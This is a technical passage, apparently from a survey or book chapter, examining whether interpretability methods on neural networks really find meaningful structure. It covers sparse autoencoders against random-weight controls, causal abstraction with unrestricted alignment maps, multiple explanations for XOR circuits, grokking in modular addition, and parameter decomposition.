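A network with random weights has no features learned in training, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

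In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced a trained network's input vectors with fresh random numbers each time a word occurred.

The theorem for one active feature suggests an explanation. A language model first turns each token into a fixed vector. Even if these vectors are random, every input lies on one of m lines, where m is the size of the vocabulary. As long as no two vectors are parallel, their directions form the only dictionary of size m that can represent every input with a single direction. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a weight matrix preserves this kind of structure, since it only changes the directions. They also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser. An autoencoder could therefore find real, unique and understandable latents that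 reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues found a better control, which did separate trained from random networks, by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the latents of later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Others had already found that autoencoders recover much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobians also differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues claim only that high description scores are not enough to show that autoencoders find what trained networks have learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

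### Random dictionaries and steering

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. By the spark theorem, codes with up to 50 active directions are almost certainly unique in this data. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

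This test may be harsher than real use. Hillar and Sommer note that recovering k active features out of m takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), even when the dictionary is known. That expression is about 101 for the artificial data, which have 100 dimensions. It is about 980 for the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, which have 160 active latents, and the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Still, the artificial data met the assumption of sparse features exactly, and reconstruction was good even though most of the features were missing.

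Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma with three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary fixed at random directions and trained only the encoder. The second could adjust each dictionary direction, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. The third kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values and learned only the dictionary and the thresholds above which latents become active.

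| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Descriptions also predicted the latents of the version with near-random directions almost as well, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

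However, the "near random" constraint is looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could align these latents quite closely with real features. The truly random dictionary and the random encoder did clearly worse in both rows of the table. The random dictionary matched the trained one mainly in a test of whether a single latent could predict a simple property of a text. With tens of thousands of latents, a lucky match on that test is likely.

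The most common defence of sparse autoencoders is that their latents work as controls. When researchers artificially activate a latent, the model's text often changes in the way the latent's description predicts. The editing test is a stricter version that replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still expecting Parisians to speak French. A trained selector chooses which latents to replace, which helps explain how even random directions can score around 0.6.

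Successful steering is evidence that a direction affects the output, so it supports Realisation better than a good description does. It offers little support for Uniqueness, because many directions can have the same effect. Suppose later layers detect a property by taking a weighted sum of the activations. Half of all directions then increase that sum. If we also require ten other such sums to stay the same, the directions that meet both conditions in Gemma still fill half of a space with 2,294 dimensions. Many different latents could therefore steer the model successfully, and a researcher who wants only to control it could use any of them.

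## Circuits: when a matching algorithm can always be found

To explain how a network gets from its input to its output, researchers need a circuit, meaning an algorithm whose steps correspond to steps in the network. A list of features does not provide this. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. How strongly passing this test supports Realisation for a whole computation depends on how freely they may choose which activations stand for which variable in the algorithm. With complete freedom, they can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task.

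### Swapping one variable

Psychologists test abstract reasoning with a task about two pairs of objects. The question is whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. As a formula, the answer is

(a == b) == (c == d),

where == gives true if its two sides are equal and false otherwise. For 1, 1, 0, 0 both pairs match, so the answer is true. It is also true for 1, 0, 1, 0, because neither pair matches, and false for 1, 0, 0, 0. A natural algorithm works out L = (a == b) and R = (c == d), then compares L with R.

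Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that follows this algorithm when its inputs are 0 or 1. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c).

The sum of the first two, p, is 0 if a equals b and 1 if not. The sum of the other two, q, does the same for c and d. The rest of the network computes

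ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

and we read zero as true and a positive number as false.

Suppose the network is processing the *base* input 1, 1, 0, 0. We overwrite its first two neurons with the values they take for the *source* input 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Input | First layer | p | q | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |
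| Base after the swap | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false |

The same swap in the algorithm changes L from true to false and leaves R true, so the network's answer should become false, and it does. Without the swap, both inputs give true, so the network cannot have passed the test by copying the source's answer.

Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100%, because the network and the algorithm agree on all 256 combinations of a base and a source.

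An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects under some mapping between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not determine where the network represents each variable. The stricter *constructive* version assigns each variable its own group of neurons, such as the first two neurons for the variable L.

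The test can also rule an algorithm out. Another correct algorithm stores only a and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. Under this algorithm, copying a = 1 into the base 0, 0, 0, 0 should make the first pair stop matching, while copying it into 1, 1, 0, 0 should change nothing. But the network's first layer has discarded a and kept only the comparison, so it is the same for both bases, and no swap of its contents can produce both results.

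### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that researchers could not find separate neurons for L and R in a network trained on the equality task, but could find both variables by rotating a layer's activation space.

Suppose one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Overwriting just one neuron changes both p and q. To change only p, we can change coordinates by recovering p and q from the two neurons, then replace p and convert back. For example, if p = 0 and q = 1, the neurons hold 1 and −1. Setting p to 1 changes them to 2 and 0.

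An *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into variables. It has to be invertible so that we can translate the result of a swap back into activations. In distributed alignment search, researchers decide how many of the map's output coordinates each variable gets. They then train the map until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's, and measure the accuracy on swaps not used in training.

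Most researchers use only linear alignment maps, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some networks may store information in other ways, so there is a case for allowing more powerful maps.

### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we allow every invertible map. They make five assumptions:

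1. We can list the possible inputs, as we can for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without ties.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

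Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. The match holds for every swap that uses values from real inputs, including values that arise after earlier swaps.

The small network above violates the second assumption, so we could rule out an algorithm. Larger networks often satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies it if it uses exact arithmetic. They also passed 1.28 million inputs through an MLP trained on the equality task and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but in practice these models seem able to produce nearly every token.

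The equality task illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a network solves the task and produces different activations for each of the 16 possible inputs. We read each input as a binary number, so 1, 1, 0, 0 is 12 and 1, 0, 1, 0 is 10. The alignment map turns the activations for input number i into the code (i, i). We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable and leave the second as the spare. The first coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out the variable from it, whatever the variable is.

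Swapping the variable from source 10 into base 12 gives the code (10, 12). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We look up the answer that the algorithm requires and pick any unused activations that make the rest of the network output that answer. The answer is false for the algorithm that stores L, as in the table, and true for the algorithm that stores a, because a is 1 in both inputs. There are 240 such mixed codes, and we can match the same network to either algorithm by changing the answers we assign to them.

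With infinitely many inputs, we must never run out of unused activations. We can list all the inputs and all the swaps, but the activations that lead to a given answer are too numerous to list, because a small enough change to an activation leaves a clear answer unchanged. Some activations are therefore always unused, so the map remains invertible. The proof repeats this construction for each layer that holds a variable.

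As in Kolmogorov's construction, the codes are only addresses. They index a table of answers contained in the inverse of the map, and everything that distinguishes one algorithm from another is in that table. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. The existence of an unrestricted alignment map is therefore no evidence for Realisation. Uniqueness also fails, because every algorithm for the task has such a map.

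### Perfect scores from random networks

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power: single neurons with no change of coordinates, linear maps, and reversible neural networks, which can transform activation space nonlinearly.

They started with the equality task, replacing each object with a list of four numbers. The network was an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons. After it had learned the task, linear maps matched it to the algorithm with L and R much less well in the third layer than in the first two, but non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect match in all three. A researcher who tried only linear maps might infer that the network had merged the two variables by the third layer.

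They also tried an MLP with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem does not cover this network because the network violates the fifth assumption. The map could still score well because accuracy depends only on the answers after swaps, which the map can influence.

In practice, powerful maps did not match every algorithm. For the algorithm that stores the first object, every kind of map stayed near 50% on the trained MLP. A reversible network got above 99% only on its training examples, and only when it had just 1,000 of them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map in their proof is probably too complex for a reversible network of this size to learn.

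Their second task was to identify an indirect object. After a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. If we replace the variable's value with its value from a text in which the first person is the giver, the model should answer "Kristi" instead.

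Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned randomly initialized models of every size with the algorithm at 100% accuracy. They could also align the two smallest models after training, though less accurately, even though those models never learned the task. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match for the largest model at every stage of training, even though that model could do the task only after about 3,000 steps.

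The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. A linear map can't do much of the computation itself, so if rotating the activations is enough to isolate the variable, the earlier layers have probably computed something like it, and the later layers respond to it.

The evidence is not conclusive, because linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that a linear map may also "learn the task". A rotation in 1,024 dimensions, the width of the largest model, has more than 500,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers are inclined to see the contrast as support for linear representations but say they cannot justify this formally.

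### Old names and new names

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting because it relies on perfect information about the network and every swap. But the maps they trained also worked on sentences outside the training data. If a map for a random network generalises, it seems to reflect something real, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why this happens.

One of their additional experiments suggests an answer. The training and test sentences had been different but could contain the same names. When the researchers used separate names for training and testing, the largest model's results changed.

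| Map | Names in the test | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | familiar | short of a match | nearly perfect |
| Non-linear | familiar | perfect | perfect |
| Linear | new | no match | fairly good |
| Non-linear | new | no match | perfect |

A random network preserves which names occurred and in what order. A powerful map could learn to recognise those names and work out who is giving, and this would carry over to new sentences about the same people. The map would fail on unfamiliar names, because neither it nor the random network contains a general rule for them. Training on text gives the network something more general, which both kinds of map could use.

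Testing on new names therefore distinguishes trained from random networks even with non-linear maps, while testing on familiar names does not. This is better evidence for Realisation than high accuracy alone, though it comes from one task. The results also vary between training runs. Of five versions of the largest model, one never learned the task, and another was not matched even with non-linear maps.

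### Counting the explanations of XOR

Several explanations can fit the same network even without contrived maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two input bits.

They first searched for circuits by taking each subset of the network's neurons and connections, deleting the rest of the network, and checking whether the subset still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 that did. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

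They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 ways to assign groups of neurons to steps with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

One circuit can be interpreted in two ways. For example, suppose two neurons compute x + y and 2 − x − y for input bits x and y, and the next layers use these values to compute the output 1 − |x + y − 1|.

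| x, y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If we count activations above 0.5 as "on", the first neuron detects that at least one bit is 1, the second detects that at least one is 0, and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. If we count only activations above 1.5, the first neuron detects that both bits are 1, the second detects that both are 0, and the output is 1 when both neurons are off. Both readings are correct for all four inputs.

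An intervention does not always decide between the two readings. Suppose the later layers calculate the output as 1 minus half the absolute difference between the two neurons. We take 1, 1 as the base input and replace the first neuron's value with its value on 0, 1. Under the first reading, the neuron stays on, so the output should remain 0. Under the second, it switches from on to off, so the output should become 1. The network outputs 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

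Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates and varied the width of the two hidden layers. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median, starting from circuits | Median, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

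These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A list of all subsets often includes circuits that differ only by a connection that hardly matters. A task with four possible inputs also does little to narrow down the explanation. When the researchers increased the number of gates each network was trained on from one to four, the number of explanations fell, but it levelled off after that. Language models have to do far more with their neurons, which might reduce the number further.

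However, Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, because an explanation with one extra neuron might be completely different and just as accurate.

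### Which of the twelve neurons matter?

Researchers can list all the subsets of a small group of neurons, although they cannot list all the circuits in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this after the interpretability company Goodfire published an example. The model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

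Yavuz selected and tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rather than those 18 neurons. The questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values for the first step alone, which in this example has the answer France. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

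Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer, so neither was necessary.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the model's scores for the correct and intermediate answers. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and because the questions with low margins may differ in other ways.

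Much of the pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The effects Yavuz measured were roughly additive, so the alternatives may be different portions of one combined effect instead of separate mechanisms. Even so, a researcher who reported only one of the subsets would wrongly suggest that those particular neurons were necessary.

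Another of his experiments shows that a successful intervention can reveal very little. In a small Qwen model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons without using them to distinguish Paris from Stockholm, which zeroing alone could not have shown.

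### Putnam's rock

Philosophers faced the problem of matching algorithms to physical systems before mechanistic interpretability existed. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, are all different. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. *Computation Implementation Cognition* describes a similar claim by John Searle, that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If these arguments work, performing a particular computation doesn't distinguish a brain from a rock or a wall.

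In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that implementation has to support counterfactuals. A system implements an automaton only if it passes through the right states and would also have moved correctly from other states. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also objected to physical states assembled from arbitrary lists of alternatives, and proposed automata whose states have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

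In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the steps an automaton takes during one run of limited length.

Interchange interventions seem to meet Chalmers's requirement. Researchers set L to a value it did not have and check what happens next. Nobody can do this with Putnam's rock, whose states have meanings only for the moments already observed. The network also has to give the right answer for thousands of combinations that no input would produce.

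But the theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers all of these combinations, so every algorithm still passes if the map is unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. Intervention tests therefore meet the demand for counterfactuals but don't solve the problem that prompted it. The network's responses to the swaps are real, but the map determines which activations each swap produces, and we can choose the map to suit the algorithm.

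*Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a note on LessWrong, objects that in Putnam's mapping we can assign meanings to the rock's states only once we know the computation, whereas engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 0 and 1 before running any program. Alignment maps fall in between. Researchers fix the map before they test it on new swaps, but they train it on the algorithm's answers, and the map in the proof can't be built without all of those answers.

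### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. If we permit every map, they are willing to say that the network implements every algorithm for its task, because each map lets us control the network in its algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such claim of implementation is a good explanation.

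They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task that has two inner parts. One is L = (a == b). The other, W, computes the entire answer directly from a, b, c and d, and the output copies W. The circuit never computes whether c equals d as a separate step. But if we define R as (L == W), then L, R and the output are related exactly as in the natural algorithm.

The drawback appears when we intervene. Changing L alone does not affect the output, which depends only on W. To carry out the algorithm-level instruction "set L to false", we have to rebuild part of the circuit by giving W a new rule, which ignores a and b and gives true when c and d differ.

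Geiger and colleagues say the difference lies in prediction. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this if she went straight to the answer. They argue that an explanation can support such predictions only if its map stays close to how the system works. As evidence, they cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

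This reply restores some content to claims about circuits, but researchers still have to choose the limits. Using only linear maps is plausible because the next layer of a network takes weighted sums of its input, but linear maps could miss some variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction, and linear maps cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear variable of this kind, but most searches use linear maps, which weakens the evidence that there are none.

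*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit by using only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, but notes that the map between a given network and algorithm is still not unique. Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. Méloux and colleagues recount a warning by Aleksandar Makelov and others that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model, which is enough for some purposes.

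Another option is to allow any map but penalise its complexity. Researchers had already debated this for *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers tried limiting what a probe could memorise, comparing its accuracy with its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues report that they never agreed on a solution.

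The 16-input example suggests why complexity and prediction are connected. The table in that map has n² − n entries for n inputs, or 240 for 16 inputs and 999,000 for 1,000. A rotation has the same number of adjustable values however many inputs we test. If a map of fixed size keeps working as we add unfamiliar inputs, it cannot be a table of this kind, so its success must come from the network or from a general rule inside the map. Running the same test on a random network helps show which.

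Researchers using such tests still have to decide which inputs are relevant and how much complexity to tolerate. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another. Until someone derives these limits from how a system learns, researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should state which maps they allowed.

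## What else could make the parts meaningful

Existence theorems do not support the Meaning premise, so anyone who expects the parts of a trained network to make sense needs a reason specific to trained networks. One possible reason is that training tends to find the simpler solutions among those that fit the training examples.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. With 113 numbers instead of 12, the full addition table has 12,769 entries. Suppose a network is trained on 4,000 of them. There are about 10^18,000 ways to fill in the rest, and all of them fit the training examples perfectly, but only one follows the rule. If the network also gets the unseen entries right, the training examples alone cannot explain why, so something about the network or its training must favour the rule.

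Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do it. The networks place each number on a circle and turn addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The networks combine the angles u and v using two identities from school trigonometry:

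cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

They then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a small error could change which answer scores highest. The trained networks use several frequencies, and the numbers go around the circle a different number of times at each one. A wrong answer that scores almost 1 at one frequency usually scores lower at another, so adding the scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones.

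Nanda and colleagues found that the networks first memorised their examples, then gradually built the trigonometric circuit, and finally lost the memorising components. Accuracy on unseen questions jumped late in training, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which add noise until training removes them.

Memorisation already fitted the examples, so training clearly replaced one solution with a simpler one here. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the replacement to efficiency. Training usually penalises large weights, and the general circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller ones. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives a full set of weights for a simple network by hand. These weights produce waves that reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Training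 the network also produced periodic weights.

### Clock or pizza?

Later researchers disagreed about whether all these networks use the same algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two, which they named Clock and Pizza. Clock is the method above. Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225 degrees and that of 1 and 2 in the opposite direction, 45 degrees, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, so the network only has to detect the line.

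The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network that used Pizza at a single frequency would therefore give low-confidence answers for nearly opposite pairs, while Clock works equally well for all pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that one model can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed a single abstract algorithm for the task.

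This dispute matters more for Uniqueness than for Meaning, since a person can follow both the Clock and Pizza algorithms. A more serious limitation is that modular addition has a short, exact rule. When a task has no such rule, as with a table of random numbers, training cannot find anything simpler than memorisation.

Language lies somewhere in between, and the evidence is less direct. In the previous section, linear maps matched a language model to an algorithm better as the model learned the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder latents. Ordinary training may therefore leave more structure in individual neurons than researchers had assumed.

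### Counting the bits of a decomposition

A second reason to believe in a decomposition is that it describes the network in fewer bits than the alternatives do. This criterion, the *minimum description length* principle, can rule out decompositions that are mathematically possible.

A network might store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, and apply a 2 × 2 matrix that multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. We could give each feature its own part, which reads the strength of that feature and writes it back five times as large. But the arrows are not perpendicular, so the three parts together multiply every vector by 7.5. Reducing each part's factor from 5 to 3.33 corrects the total, but then no part alone multiplies its feature by 5.

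Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop the methods described below, extends the example to a plane containing 100 million feature directions. The matrix has four numbers, or 128 bits at 32-bit precision. A list of 100 million parts would take 100 million bits even if each part needed only one. The matrix cannot hold that much information, so it makes more sense to treat it as a single part that multiplies by 5.

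Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this principle into a method called *parameter decomposition*. Unlike sparse autoencoders, this method decomposes the weights. It looks for components that meet three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: each input requires as few of them as possible to reproduce the network's output.
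- Simplicity: each component does as little as possible.

They measure simplicity by *rank*. A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one matrices.

Suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components and we record the strength of each with 8 bits. Listing all the strengths takes 8,192 bits. If only five components are active, we can list just those, using 10 bits to identify each one and 8 for its strength, for a total of 90 bits.

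If two components are always active together, listing them separately takes 36 bits. Merging them into one component of rank two saves an identifier and takes 26 bits. But when only one is active, the merged component still takes 26 bits, while listing the active one alone takes 18. Merging therefore saves bits only if both are active in more than four ninths of the cases where at least one is.

If we record the strengths with 16 bits, this threshold rises from 44% to 62%. The boundaries between components thus depend on a precision that the researcher chooses, so description length narrows the choice of decomposition but does not fully determine it. Braun and colleagues point out that at very high precision every component has rank one, and that at zero precision the only component is the whole network.

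### How to exclude a look-up table

A decomposition can be faithful and minimal without revealing anything about the network. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 5, we can split its weight into components of 5, 5 and −5, which add up to 5. We can use the first component for half of the inputs and the second for the other half, and never use the third. Each input then needs only one component, but how we divide the inputs between the first two is arbitrary.

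*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme decomposition with one component for each training example and one more to correct the total. This decomposition amounts to a look-up table, much like the unrestricted alignment maps in the previous section.

To exclude such cases, the researchers require that we can remove the unneeded components in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the output. The three-part example fails this test because if we remove only the −5, the remaining components together multiply by 10.

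The requirement assumes that a network's mechanisms are added together in its weights. Braun and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for large networks. One reason for doubt is that a ReLU neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so removing the weights of one mechanism can change whether the neuron switches on for another.

### From toy networks to a language model

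Braun and colleagues first tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the toy network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two numbers. The components matched the true mechanisms with an average cosine of 0.998, though they were about 11% too small. Another computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function, but some components also contained traces of a second function.

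The method was sensitive to its settings and needed a lot of computation, because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using rank-one pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that convert tokens into vectors and back, which make up more than half of the model. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage. Of the 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

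Many pieces had recognisable roles. For example, one responds to the word "it" and interacts with another that responds to verbs such as "is", so together they detect phrases like "it is". When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also trained *transcoders*, which imitate a network's layers using sparse latents, and these used nearly all the latents available. Parameter decomposition therefore seems to avoid the problem of latents splitting as the dictionary grows.

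It is less clear that the decomposition is shorter than the network. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 10,000 pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million, while the matrices they came from have 28 million. The decomposition is clearly shorter only at a single position in a text, where 205 pieces take at most 0.8 million numbers, less than 3% of the number in those matrices.

The smaller description also loses accuracy. The table gives the model's prediction loss, where lower is better, and the share of the original training needed to reach the same loss.

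| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

An adversary that searches for longer causes far more damage. The model's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard scale after 20 search steps, and by 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method can resist such attacks considerably better, though they do not want complete resistance, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise in the unused pieces.

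Their study of brackets shows how readability can conflict with faithfulness. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. When the researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that makes this prediction, without requiring it to withstand an adversary, they found 14. This set failed completely when an adversary could restore other pieces. A set that could withstand the adversary needed 162 pieces, even for the shorter text "< u". Fourteen pieces are few enough for a person to study, but they don't fully explain how the model makes the prediction.

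The pieces can also be used to control the model. Bushnaq and colleagues turned the model's emoticons into surprised faces by changing what one piece writes. They had chosen a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same thing with fewer side effects.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a piece by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the contexts in which it is active, because we cannot tell from the matrix alone when the piece matters.

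Compact descriptions can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy network that computes its answer in several logical steps. Transcoders that span several layers can replace these steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts, which predict the network's behaviour correctly but hide how it reaches the answer.

### Networks designed to be readable

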